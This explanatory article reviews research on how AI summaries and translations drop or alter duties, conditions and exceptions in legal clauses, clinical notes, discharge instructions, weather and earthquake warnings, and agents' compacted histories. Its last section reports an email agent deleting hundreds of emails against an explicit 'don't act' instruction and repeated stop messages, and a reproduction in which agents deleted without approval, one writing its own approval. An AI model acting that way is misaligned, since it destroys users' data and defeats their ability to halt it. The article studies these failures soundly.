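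Legal drafters repeat words on purpose, but many writers avoid repetition as a matter of style, and a model asked to paraphrase has in effect been told to find new words. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Quebec law, where an "automobile" moves by mechanical force, while a "vehicle" can also move by human force. If an insurance policy excludes damage by automobiles and the plain-language version says "vehicles", a policyholder whose fence was hit by a bicycle may never make a claim.

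### One privacy rule and three bad summaries

Clause 8.5.1(e) of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code contains a duty, a condition and two exceptions in a single sentence. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, used it as an example for language models. It breaks down as follows:

| Part | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
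| Condition | "Suppliers not subject to the requirements of the Privacy Act" | The rule covers only companies that fall outside the federal privacy law |
| Duty | "must ensure personal information concerning a Complaint is not disclosed" | Those companies have to keep the information private |
| Exception | "except as required to manage a Complaint with the TIO" | They can share what the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman's process needs |
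| Exception | "with the express consent of the Consumer" | They can share it if the customer has clearly agreed |

*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), a study of Greek legislation, treats phrases such as "subject to" and "except where" as branches that a reader has to keep track of. This clause has several branches, and a summarizer can lose any of them. Here is one invented summary:

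> Suppliers must never disclose personal information about a complaint without the customer's express consent.

This sentence would mislead a complaints clerk at a small internet provider. When the ombudsman needs a document, the clerk might refuse to send it until the customer signs a form, although the clause doesn't require one. The delay would hurt the customer the rule protects. A clerk at a company covered by the Privacy Act might also follow the sentence without checking the Act.

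A second summary keeps the condition and mentions both exceptions:

> Suppliers outside the Privacy Act should keep complaint information confidential unless the customer agrees or the ombudsman is involved.

A manager who reads "should" might treat confidentiality as good practice and skip it when it costs money. A customer whose details have leaked might conclude that the company broke no rule. "Agrees" is also looser than "express consent", so staff might count silence as agreement. If "involved" is enough to permit disclosure, staff might send the ombudsman a whole file when the case needs one letter.

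The third summary contains nearly all the right keywords:

> Suppliers outside the Privacy Act must disclose complaint information when the ombudsman needs it or the customer consents.

Suppose a journalist shows a consent form signed by the customer to a new employee who is relying on this summary. The employee would think the company had to hand over the file, but the clause only allows it to. The summary also omits the requirement to keep information private in all other cases, which was the point of the rule.

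### Turning rules into logic

Horner and colleagues wanted models to convert clauses like this one into defeasible deontic logic, a notation for rules that other rules can override. A rule has the form

a₁, …, aₙ ⇒ c

where a₁ to aₙ are the conditions and c is the conclusion. The marks [O], [F] and [P] before a conclusion mean that the action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. The privacy clause could become:

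- r₁: supplier outside the Privacy Act, complaint information ⇒ [F] disclose
- r₂: ombudsman complaint requires disclosure ⇒ [P] disclose
- r₃: customer expressly consents ⇒ [P] disclose
- r₂ > r₁ and r₃ > r₁

The last line means that the permissions override the ban when they conflict with it. In this notation, the third summary deletes r₁ and changes [P] to [O] in the other two rules.

A model in the study made a similar mistake with another clause, which lets a supplier close a complaint only if the customer consents or the supplier has complied with certain other clauses. The model wrote that the customer's consent obliges the supplier to close the complaint. This error came from an early version of the prompt and did not recur after the researchers improved it. In a later comparison with an older, rule-based system, all of the models' labels for obligation, permission and prohibition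 were correct, while the older system had labeled 47 of 49 correctly.

With the best prompt, GPT-4o generated 47 rules. Of these, 42 had the same conclusion as a rule written by experts, but only 32 also had the same conditions. Some of the mismatches were probably harmless, because the scoring penalized models for splitting one rule into several or for including valid details that the experts had left out. The test covered only three subsections of one code. Still, it suggests that anyone checking a summary should check the "if" and "unless" clauses at least as carefully as the verb.

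In *One Step at a Time* (2026), researchers rewrote companies' operating procedures with RFC 2119 keywords so that AI agents would follow them better. Adding the keywords alone made almost no difference. When the rewrite also spelled out decision thresholds, unusual cases and the software tool for each step, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61% to 83%.

Experts don't always agree on what a rule means. Horner and colleagues gave the models a sample answer for the privacy clause that makes disclosure obligatory when the ombudsman requests it. The clause itself only exempts such disclosure from the ban, although a duty to cooperate might well exist elsewhere. The researchers also cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act into logic. Even after the coders agreed on a common set of terms, only 26% to 53% of their rules corresponded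 in meaning. A checker that compares a summary with a statute's meaning may therefore be comparing it with one lawyer's reading.

### How models use and read words of obligation

Two studies look at how models handle these words in general. Neither tested summaries, so they can suggest which mistakes to look for but not how common those mistakes are in summaries.

Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, counted how often human and AI-generated texts contained "must", "should", "have to" and similar expressions. The AI texts had fewer in every comparison. Per 10,000 words, the AI and human rates were 7.6 and 25.7 in short stories, 25.3 and 52.9 in student essays, and 21.8 and 29.2 in answers to questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote stories with about as few of these expressions as GPT-4o did.

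The results for individual words don't support the conclusion that models delete obligations. On average across news-style narratives and answers to questions, the models used "should" and "have to" less than people did, but used "must" (3.4 against 2.5) and "need to" (5.3 against 4.4) slightly more. If models carried these habits into rewriting a technical standard, they might replace "should" with "need to" and make advice sound compulsory. This is only a guess, because Hart and colleagues studied newly written text, where a model has no original "should" to preserve, and they say that legal writing may show different patterns. They also counted words regardless of sense, so the "must" in "the keys must be in the car" counted the same as the "must" in "you must lock the car".

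In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to sentences about everyday situations that carried no obligation, then asked models whether the results were deontic. GPT-4o classified 2% of the original sentences as deontic and 98% of the altered ones. On average, the models classified 86% of the sentences with "must" as deontic and 79% of those with "should". If a model treats the two words as nearly equivalent, it may not preserve the difference between them in a summary.

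The question was a poor one, though, because "You should take an umbrella" is advice, which linguists would call deontic, so "yes" is a defensible answer. More worryingly, the pattern persisted when Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence was an obligation, or whether it mandated compliance in all cases, even though the answer to both is clearly no for the umbrella sentence.

The added words also influenced people, but less than they influenced GPT-4o. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), ratings of the everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33 for people and from 0.10 to 4.90 for GPT-4o. The model also missed duties when the keyword was absent. People gave a set of sentences about duties, without any of the added words, an average rating of 3.11, while GPT-4o gave them 0.30. Contracts contain many such sentences. For example, "The tenant is responsible for repairs"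 can require the tenant to pay for a new boiler, even though it doesn't contain the word "must".

A third experiment comes closer to legal rewriting. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made small changes to sentences from two Quebec statutes, such as replacing "doit" (must) with "peut" (may), and asked a DeepSeek model to score how well each altered sentence preserved the legal meaning. The average score was 4.72 out of 10 when "must" became "may", but 8.02 when "may" became "must".

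The high score for adding a duty is a serious problem. Suppose a statute says that an agency may suspend a driver's license, and a summary says that it must. A driver who reads the summary has no reason to ask for leniency. The summary is also false, not just weaker than the statute. Baral concludes that the model was judging how severe a change was rather than whether the law stayed the same. The high score is partly due to the scoring instructions, which deducted one point per error, however large. No lawyers rated the altered sentences, but a lawyer would be very unlikely to call "may" and "must" equivalent.

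### Tests on contracts, statutes and rulings

Beauchemin and colleagues seem to have run the closest direct test on contracts. They had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 passages from Quebec insurance forms and asked five law students to score each result from 1 to 10 for "legal meaning", which covers details and exceptions as well as whether the text misrepresents the law. The students first chose a range (accurate, imprecise or off-track) and then deducted a point for each error. Errors could be omissions, such as a missing limit on coverage, or "confusions", such as a wrong deadline for reporting a claim.

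The students disagreed so much that their scores are weak evidence of how good the simplifications were. Two students' scores for the same passage matched only 26% of the time. When Baral reanalyzed the data, three of the students averaged 7.61 and the other two 4.34. On 63% of the passages, the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that the stricter students may have drawn on knowledge of context and case law. The students also saw each passage without the rest of the contract, so it was hard for them to tell whether a missing exception appeared in the next clause.

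Baral reports that omission was the most common type of error, as one would expect from simplification, but nobody has broken the omissions down into lost duties, conditions and exceptions. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, found missing exceptions in contract clauses that models had written from scratch. A panel of three language models scored 8,956 clauses from four small, cheap models, and people checked about 10%. One panel member, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had also written some of the clauses. The panel rated about 59% as ambiguous or problematic. In one example, GPT-5.4 Nano limited a provider's liability to the fees paid but left out the usual exceptions for fraud, breach of confidentiality and intellectual property infringement. The clause would look complete to a customer who had never seen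 those exceptions.

The study rated each clause by the worst of its nine scores. The same rule makes sense for summaries. If a contract summary has nine accurate sentences but omits one exception, a score of 90% would overstate its safety for the person to whom the exception applies.

*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes an expert's review of AI summaries of court rulings. The models usually identified the subject of the case and the decision, but they often left out key arguments and the statutes that influenced the outcome. Some summaries contradicted themselves about the result. According to one, the Supreme Court had both dismissed the case and refused to dismiss it. Readers can notice a contradiction like this from the summary alone, but they have no such warning when a statute is missing.

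Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of summaries of drug or safety regulations. The nearest work, *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026), concerns drafting. It has models review standards for errors, including whether "shall", "should" or "may" suits its clause. A similar check could compare the verbs in a summary with those in its source, but a model that reviews standards well might still fail at this comparison.

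### Why legal translation is harder

*AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (Biel, 2026) identifies the mismatch between legal systems' terms as the principal challenge of legal translation, because a legal term gets its meaning from a particular jurisdiction. For example, a notary public in most US states mainly witnesses signatures, while a "notario público" in much of Latin America is a highly trained lawyer. A Spanish translation that uses "notario" for an American notary reads naturally, but it may lead an immigrant to pay for legal advice from someone who isn't allowed to give it.

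Professional translators report inconsistent and unsuitable terminology as one of the main weaknesses of machine translation in legal work. Biel also cites a study in which language models handled terms better than older translation systems did, so the problem may be shrinking. But consistency alone wouldn't solve it, because a translation can use the wrong term, such as "notario", every time.

Biel warns that language models can produce "over-fluent but legally inaccurate formulations", and that the polish makes errors harder to notice. In a 2023 survey of 24 institutions, about 80% of respondents used machine translation for legal texts, but translators generally treat its output as suggestions and are especially selective with binding documents, which gives them some protection against such errors. A tenant who pastes a lease into a translation app lacks their training and usually has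 no second version to compare.

Translation can also remove deliberate ambiguity. Legislators use words such as "reasonable" because they can't foresee every case, and they leave courts to decide what the words cover. Parties to a contract may do the same because they couldn't agree on a number. A translator who replaces "within a reasonable time" with "within 30 days" makes the text clearer but adds a deadline that the original didn't set.

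*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses the classic example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule leaves open whether ambulances are banned. A translator who renders "vehicle" as "private car" exempts them, and readers of the translation won't know that the original was ambiguous. The paper also describes how the US judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to explore the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". He was openly asking about a disputed word, so other people could object to the answer, whereas a translation system makes the same kind of choice without disclosing it.

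The usual way to resolve an unclear sentence is to ask its author, which works for a discharge note but not for a law. A legislature can't answer, and it may have been vague on purpose, so the translation should be equally vague. If the target language has no equally vague word, the reader needs to know that the translation is narrower than the law.

A short, everyday question can have legal consequences. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, cite *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018) as an example of language technology in policing. A Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke little English, and used Google Translate to ask permission to search the car. The Spanish question, "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", is grammatical, but "buscar" means "to look for", so it was closer to "Can I look for the car?" The trooper took the response as consent and found several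 kilograms of illegal drugs.

The federal court excluded the drugs as evidence. Prosecutors had to prove that Cruz-Zamora had clearly and knowingly agreed to a search, and an answer to a different question could not prove that. The judge also rejected their argument that the trooper had relied on the translation in good faith, reasoning that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a warrantless search.

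## Missing facts and changed instructions in medical and emergency text

Medical researchers have done more than legal researchers to count the omissions in AI summaries, and some have also rated how severely each omission could harm a patient.

### What clinical notes leave out

The most detailed count comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a clinical note from each of 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They did this with 18 combinations of prompts and procedures, which produced 450 notes.

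Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two doctors on each. They compared every sentence of a note with the transcript and marked unsupported sentences as hallucinations. They also checked every sentence of the transcript and marked it as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

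| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors | Major errors per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 | 19 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that inventions are more likely to do harm than omissions. This is true per error, since 44% of the inventions were major, compared with 17% of the omissions. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained over three times as many major omissions as major inventions.

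The two error rates also have different denominators. A consultation includes greetings and small talk that no note should keep, so 3.45% understates how much of the relevant content was omitted. If half the transcript sentences were irrelevant, the rate for the rest would be about 7%. More than half of the major omissions were about the patient's current problems, and about a third were about medical history, medication, family or social background.

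The prompt made a large difference. Each row below compares two sets of notes on the same 25 consultations:

| Change | Inventions | Major omissions |
|---|---|---|
| New template, with rules to record negative findings, keep quantities and write "unknown" for gaps | 4 major → 1 major | 24 → 10 |
| Extra step that extracts a list of facts before the model writes the note | 4 major → 25 major | 24 → 47 |
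| Stricter headings and writing rules for notes in a fixed data format | 4 in all → 3 in all | 61 → 0 |

In the first row, the old prompt included a warning that every decision was "life or death". The new one replaced that warning with a list of things to keep, such as the dose and frequency of each drug. Naming the critical items probably works better than demanding accuracy, which would fit the poor results that Peters and Chin-Yee got from a general instruction to avoid inaccuracies. The failure of the extra step is more surprising. It may have failed because a list of facts is itself a summary, and the model can't put back what the list left out.

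The zero in the last row may not hold for new patients, because Asgari and colleagues tuned and tested the prompts for their own product on the same 25 conversations. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may need less prompt tuning.

Doctors also leave things out of their notes. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per note in notes written by people. The 450 AI-generated notes in their own study averaged 0.4 inventions and 3.8 omissions. The comparison is loose because different reviewers applied different criteria, but it suggests that the realistic alternative to an AI-generated note is also imperfect.

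*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes that found six omissions. Six physicians had written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of those 36 notes also lacked the item missing from the AI draft. The authors infer that the missing items were of little importance. That seems plausible for most of them, but 15 of the handwritten notes did include the item, and several doctors can overlook the same important information.

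The same audit found one invented treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft deleted it, and the one who left it in had the least experience. A doctor reading the draft can see an invented splint, but not an allergy that was left out.

Overall quality scores can hide missing content. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a study at a Dutch academic hospital in which eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which of each pair a physician had written. The AI summaries were less complete, about as correct and more concise. Both kinds had a median total of 14 out of 15, since the scoring gave brevity as much weight as completeness. Trust differed more, with both reviewers trusting 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the AI ones, and they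 rejected nine of the AI summaries.

Inventions sometimes outnumber omissions. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, researchers at a Japanese hospital used Asgari and colleagues' two grades and found 19 inventions, ten of them major, and one omission, also major. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports both kinds of error in summaries of 100 emergency visits by two older OpenAI models. Their potential for harm was low on average, but a rare serious error could still harm a patient.

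Most studies don't grade harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization, only one of which analyzed risks to patients. The reported rates of invented content ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, so a hospital can't assume another hospital's figure applies to its own software.

There seems to be no comparable sentence-by-sentence test for drug labels. The critical items on these labels are contraindications (conditions that rule a drug out) and boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings the FDA requires). A summary could correctly report that triptans treat migraine but leave out that people with coronary artery disease must not take them. This would count as only one missing sentence, even though the omission could be fatal.

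### Discharge instructions in other languages

Patients who leave an emergency department often have to act on written instructions the same night. In 2019, Khoong and colleagues tested Google Translate on such instructions and found potentially harmful errors in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones.

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* is a more recent comparison in four languages. Professional translators graded 148 sections from 34 sets of instructions without knowing which versions came from a machine. These are the percentages with at least one error that could affect the patient's care:

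| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Whole sets, AI | Whole sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7 | 7 | 24 | 12 |
| Vietnamese | 41 | 14 | 82 | 38 |
| Simplified Chinese | 52 | 20 | 88 | 59 |
| Somali | 92 | 13 | 97 | 32 |

The two studies counted different units and defined harm differently, so the increase from 8% to 52% for Chinese doesn't mean that machine translation got worse. Khoong and colleagues counted sentences, while the other study counted sections, which can contain many sentences. If 8% of sentences had a harmful error and the errors were independent, a ten-sentence section would have a 57% chance of containing at least one.

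The differences between languages are more informative because the same study measured them in the same way. If a hospital tested its software in Spanish and then started using it for Somali, the share of sections with errors would rise from 7% to 92%. Even in Spanish, eight AI sets had a serious error, compared with four professional ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 34 sets a real doubling could easily go undetected. The professional translations were also far from perfect, particularly in Chinese.

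Newer studies of language models have mostly tested Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a small pilot, reviewers judged the translations by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet clinically acceptable and flagged one case for regional vocabulary. The paper also cites a study of 20 pediatric instructions in which OpenAI's GPT-4o did about as well as interpreters. These results are encouraging for Spanish speakers but can't show whether the gap for Somali has narrowed.

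Whether an imperfect translation is acceptable depends partly on the alternative. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites a finding that only 8% of patients who preferred another language got their discharge instructions in it. Even a flawed translation may help more than an English sheet that the patient can't read. Court and colleagues argue that comparing software with no help at all sets too low a standard, because US law entitles these patients and callers to qualified human help.

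Both points have merit, and which matters more depends on whether the software provides a translation that would not otherwise exist or replaces a human translator. The patient with a Spanish sheet at home probably had no translator for the software to replace. But in Court and colleagues' own case, their city already provides human interpreters for emergency phone calls. It has now added machine translation for text messages to 911, the US emergency number, and a local news report presented the new service as a substitute for interpreters.

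The 911 center's staff had no data on how accurate the translations were, and no human translator checked them. Two people accompanying Court and colleagues tried the service in their own languages. In Arabic, it supported only formal Modern Standard Arabic, which people seldom use in text messages. It recognized Nepali only in the Devanagari script, although most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters.

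The design also makes it unlikely that anyone will notice a missing "not". The dispatcher sees the original message and its translation but usually can't read the original. The person texting can read the original but never sees the translation, and the service doesn't disclose that it uses machine translation.

### Earthquake instructions tested on readers

Most of these studies asked experts to compare an output with its source. In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026) instead asked readers what they would do. The researchers had ChatGPT-4o translate an 892-word page of earthquake advice from an Australian state government's website into Chinese and Spanish in October 2024, with no instructions beyond the request to translate.

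The researchers picked out the passages that looked wrong or ambiguous, cut the English text to 442 words built around them, and shortened the translations to match. This kept the session to about 40 minutes but made the translations look worse than they were, so the results describe suspect phrases rather than typical sentences.

The readers were 62 Chinese-speaking students of translation in Melbourne (the results table counts 65) and 55 Spanish-speaking undergraduates in Tarragona. They saw only the translation and answered multiple-choice questions as if they had to survive an earthquake.

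The first instruction was "Drop to the ground". In English, this means getting into a position from which a person can crawl under a table. The Chinese verb, *pa-xia*, also covers lying face down, which is dangerous when things are falling. Students looked at four pictures of body positions and could choose more than one. About half of the 144 Chinese choices were wrong, compared with a handful of the Spanish ones. The exact Chinese figure is uncertain because the paper's text gives 69 unsafe choices and its table gives 75 wrong ones. The question asked which pictures did *not* match the instruction, which may have confused some students.

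Another instruction tells people not to use a doorway unless they know it is load-bearing and close by. The Spanish translation used "puerta", which normally means the door itself. Only 44% of the Spanish readers understood that they should not shelter under the frame. Others thought they should not walk through a doorway (27%) or open a door (19%). Someone who reads the sentence as a ban on opening doors could still stand under a weak frame, which the instruction is meant to prevent. Among readers of the Chinese translation, 66% chose the right meaning.

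A check of the wording could easily pass the Spanish sentence, because it keeps the "not" and the whole exception, and "door" is close in meaning to "doorway". But the English relies on readers knowing the old advice to stand in a doorway during an earthquake. Without that knowledge, readers could take "do not use a door" in several ways, and only asking them what to do next reveals which.

Reader tests can also show that people correctly understand a phrase that looks wrong. The Chinese translation of "take cover" used a verb more common in war reporting, where it means firing to protect one's comrades. A linguist would probably mark it as an error, but 94% of readers understood that they should find something to shelter under. The Spanish translation of "proceed cautiously", an instruction to drivers after the shaking stops, looked harmless, but 73% of readers took it to mean only that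 they should keep being careful, not that they should drive on. Ayvazyan and colleagues consider this a minor risk, since a driver who stays put is in little danger.

This kind of testing doesn't replace comparison with the source. Ayvazyan and colleagues had to compare the texts first to decide which phrases to ask about, so a critical item that nobody suspected would have gone untested. They also didn't test people reading the English original, so some of the confusion may come from "drop" and "use a doorway" rather than from the translations. They suggest rewriting the English, for example as "sit or crawl on the floor". Their readers were university students in a classroom, who probably did better than a frightened and less educated public would.

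### What a better prompt changed, and what revisers missed

Ayvazyan and colleagues then tried a simple remedy. They asked ChatGPT to list the features of the best warning texts in each language and to revise its translation accordingly. They call the list a discourse-specific prompt because it describes how a particular kind of text should be written for particular readers.

The new versions had shorter sentences and more bullet points, and the Chinese one put the action first. The Spanish "puerta" (door) became "marco de puerta" (door frame), and in Chinese an ambiguous "simple list" became a checklist of safety steps. But the Chinese word for "drop" did not change, and the Chinese doorway instruction was clearer but still ambiguous. The researchers judged the new versions much easier to act on, but they didn't repeat the multiple-choice questions to measure this.

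ChatGPT also listed the misleading Spanish phrase for "proceed cautiously" as replaced, but the phrase was still there. Someone checking revisions therefore cannot safely rely on a model's own list of them.

The students were not reliable checkers either. When they revised the first translation with the English in front of them, only 13% of the Spanish group corrected "puerta". Of those who left the word alone, 30% then called ChatGPT's correct revision unjustified. The Chinese group tended to err in the other direction, with 44% preferring ChatGPT's new doorway sentence to their own, apparently because it read more naturally.

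So requiring human review of every translation doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will see the problem. Ayvazyan and colleagues still want human revision, partly because somebody has to be accountable when a warning fails. Some errors disappear as models improve. By April 2025, the plain request to translate produced "door frame" in Spanish, but the problem with "drop" remained.

### Weather warnings from an automatic translator

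Canada's Météo system, an early success for machine translation, translated weather forecasts from 1977 to 2001. It translated about 80% of its material and passed the rest to people, according to an early report that Ayvazyan and colleagues cite. This in effect flagged the material that needed human attention. A language model produces a fluent version of every sentence, so an agency that uses one needs another way to find the doubtful translations.

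The US National Weather Service began its AI translation program in 2021 and chose the company Lilt to build the software. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how bilingual forecasters in Puerto Rico corrected the model's drafts and how the system stored the corrected sentences for reuse. By 2023, translating a hurricane advisory took five to seven minutes, down from 45 minutes to an hour. The system can also translate urgent warnings with no person involved.

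Publicity for the program, such as the University of Illinois' *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool translating life-saving weather warnings across US* (2026), cites accuracy above 95%. But the published 95% score measures how closely the model's word predictions matched the forecasters' edits. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues acknowledge that Lilt doesn't calculate this score for fully automatic translations. The score therefore doesn't show that a tornado warning is accurate when no forecaster has read it.

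To check some of its translations, the Weather Service uses backtranslation. A second, untrained model turns each translation back into English, and software scores how close the result is to the original. These scores can be misleading. The Spanish output for "Tropical Weather Outlook" was identical to a human translator's version, but it scored 0.72 out of 1 on COMET, a measure of similarity in meaning. The French output scored 0.94, although it had changed "outlook" to "forecast". Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues chose this short phrase as an illustration and caution that it doesn't represent the model's overall performance.

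*Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program's software flags gaps in meaning and sends the results to an internal dashboard, where staff can see which products and languages need retraining. This may improve future warnings, but the public gets a standard disclaimer that a translation "may contain omissions and errors" and that "the English text is always the authorized version".

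This general notice doesn't flag specific information losses, and it refers people to a text that many of them can't read. Readers can also give each translation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but these ratings are unlikely to reveal omissions.

Lilt's research into regional terms and a poll of the agency's bilingual staff improved the vocabulary. The Puerto Rican forecasters used "tronada" for "thunderstorm", which is correct Spanish, but Cuban and Mexican colleagues did not recognize it, so the program switched to "tormenta" and "tormenta eléctrica". A comparison with the forecasters' old translations would have given "tronada" a perfect score.

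Other companies' software can retranslate an accurate warning badly after it is published. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook automatically translated a Spanish post from the National Hurricane Center into English and turned the term for "storm surge" into "cyclonic dizziness", an error readers noticed because the phrase is absurd.

### The 2025 pause and the service today

On April 1, 2025, the Weather Service announced that it had paused automatic translation because its contract with Lilt had lapsed. Eos' *Weather Alert Translations on Hold Until Further Notice* (2025) reports that the agency announced the contract's renewal on April 24 and expected translation to resume by April 28.

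Without translations, people have to rely on the English. PBS's *National Weather Service pauses severe weather alerts in Spanish and other languages* describes a Spanish-speaking family who misunderstood the English alerts during the 2021 tornadoes in Kentucky and thought they should shelter on a higher floor, when the usual advice is to go to the lowest. Even a literal translation might not have been enough. The University of Illinois attributes an earlier failure to the lack of a Spanish equivalent for "warning".

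Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the resumed program's annual contract fell from about $1 million to $600,000, leaving the agency with limited ability to improve its models. Errors found through the dashboard may therefore take longer to fix.

In January 2026, GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, reported in *Weather Safety* that the service covered five languages: Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. About a quarter of local forecast offices took part, along with the National Hurricane Center. GAO criticized the lack of measurable goals and recommended a new plan, which the weather agency agreed to write. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, officials and others told GAO that the translations needed human review. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues' 2026 poster lists up to 12 languages,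 and in June the University of Illinois reported that more than 30 offices were using the system. The National Weather Service's *NWS Product Translations* page still calls the website experimental.

For emergency alerts on mobile phones, the Weather Service uses Spanish templates instead of the AI translations, partly because phone networks can't carry every Spanish character. From 2028, US carriers will have to support template alerts in English and 14 other languages. Templates are attractive because people can translate and check the wording before an emergency, and only the details have to change. Ayvazyan and colleagues' group has recommended templates for the same reason. But evacuation orders usually come from state and local authorities, and GAO found that between December 2019 and December 2024, these authorities sent most of their phone alerts only in English.

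## Instructions lost when an AI agent summarizes its own history

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools to read files, search the web or send email. At each step, the model receives the history of the task so far, including the user's instructions, its own earlier messages and whatever the tools returned. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the history of a long task eventually exceeds that limit. Compaction makes room by replacing the history with a summary, which the agent itself then reads as it continues the task.

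### From a long history to a short summary

The program that runs the agent counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the history. When the count reaches a threshold, the program compacts the history by asking a model to summarize the work so far and replacing the history with the summary. The agent then continues from the summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual threshold at 90% to 95% of the context window. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found that Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI all replace their history with a model-written summary.

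*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that compacting histories of about 100,000 tokens made them 182 times shorter on average, which is like reducing a novel to a page. Requests for such summaries are mostly for what the agent needs to continue its task. An agent can continue without an instruction like "don't delete anything yet", but, as Salle and colleagues point out, it needs that instruction to continue correctly.

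After compaction, an agent usually has only the summary, whereas a patient with a bad summary of a discharge note may still have the original. Nothing in the agent's summary marks where an instruction was lost, and the user may also be unable to check it for missing instructions. OpenAI describes the compacted item its service returns as opaque and not meant for people to interpret.

### The deleted inbox

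In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked an AI assistant called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Her request, which Willison (2026) reproduces, ended with "don't action until I tell you to". The assistant started deleting emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to her computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were lost.

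Yue explained that the request had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction". Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she called it a "rookie mistake". The test could not have revealed the problem because the history never got long enough to need a summary.

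Yue's explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. A screenshot shows her writing "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW" while the deletions continued, and losing an old instruction doesn't explain why an agent would ignore new ones.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the failure. They gave an agent running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent could delete emails without separate approval. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarized it using the prompt that OpenClaw uses. A scripted user then sent a message such as "Keep going", which never gave permission to delete.

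In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. When the scripted user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%). These percentages are imprecise because the researchers produced the 100 sessions by continuing each of 20 runs with five different phrases. The results therefore rest on 20 summaries, only five of which kept the instruction.

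Repeating the instruction did not always stop the agent from deleting emails. In one session, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement, then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. The summaries may have contributed, since at least one had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, and restoring a missing instruction doesn't undo that change.

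### How many instructions survive

Wang and colleagues then measured the loss more broadly. They wrote 15 constraints, which are standing instructions about how to work, such as "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form." They inserted one at a time near the start of long histories of chats, tool use and web research. On average, 17% of the constraints survived compaction.

That average covers very different results. Two of the eight methods don't write summaries. One keeps the last five turns and the other deletes less important words, and both lost practically every constraint. Without them, the average would be about 23%. GPT-5.4 mini with OpenClaw's prompt had the best result, keeping 98% of constraints in research histories, but it kept only 6.7% in chats. The researchers had built each chat history from many separate conversations, so a summarizer might have thought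 the constraint applied only to the first one, even though the constraint began with "For the rest of this session".

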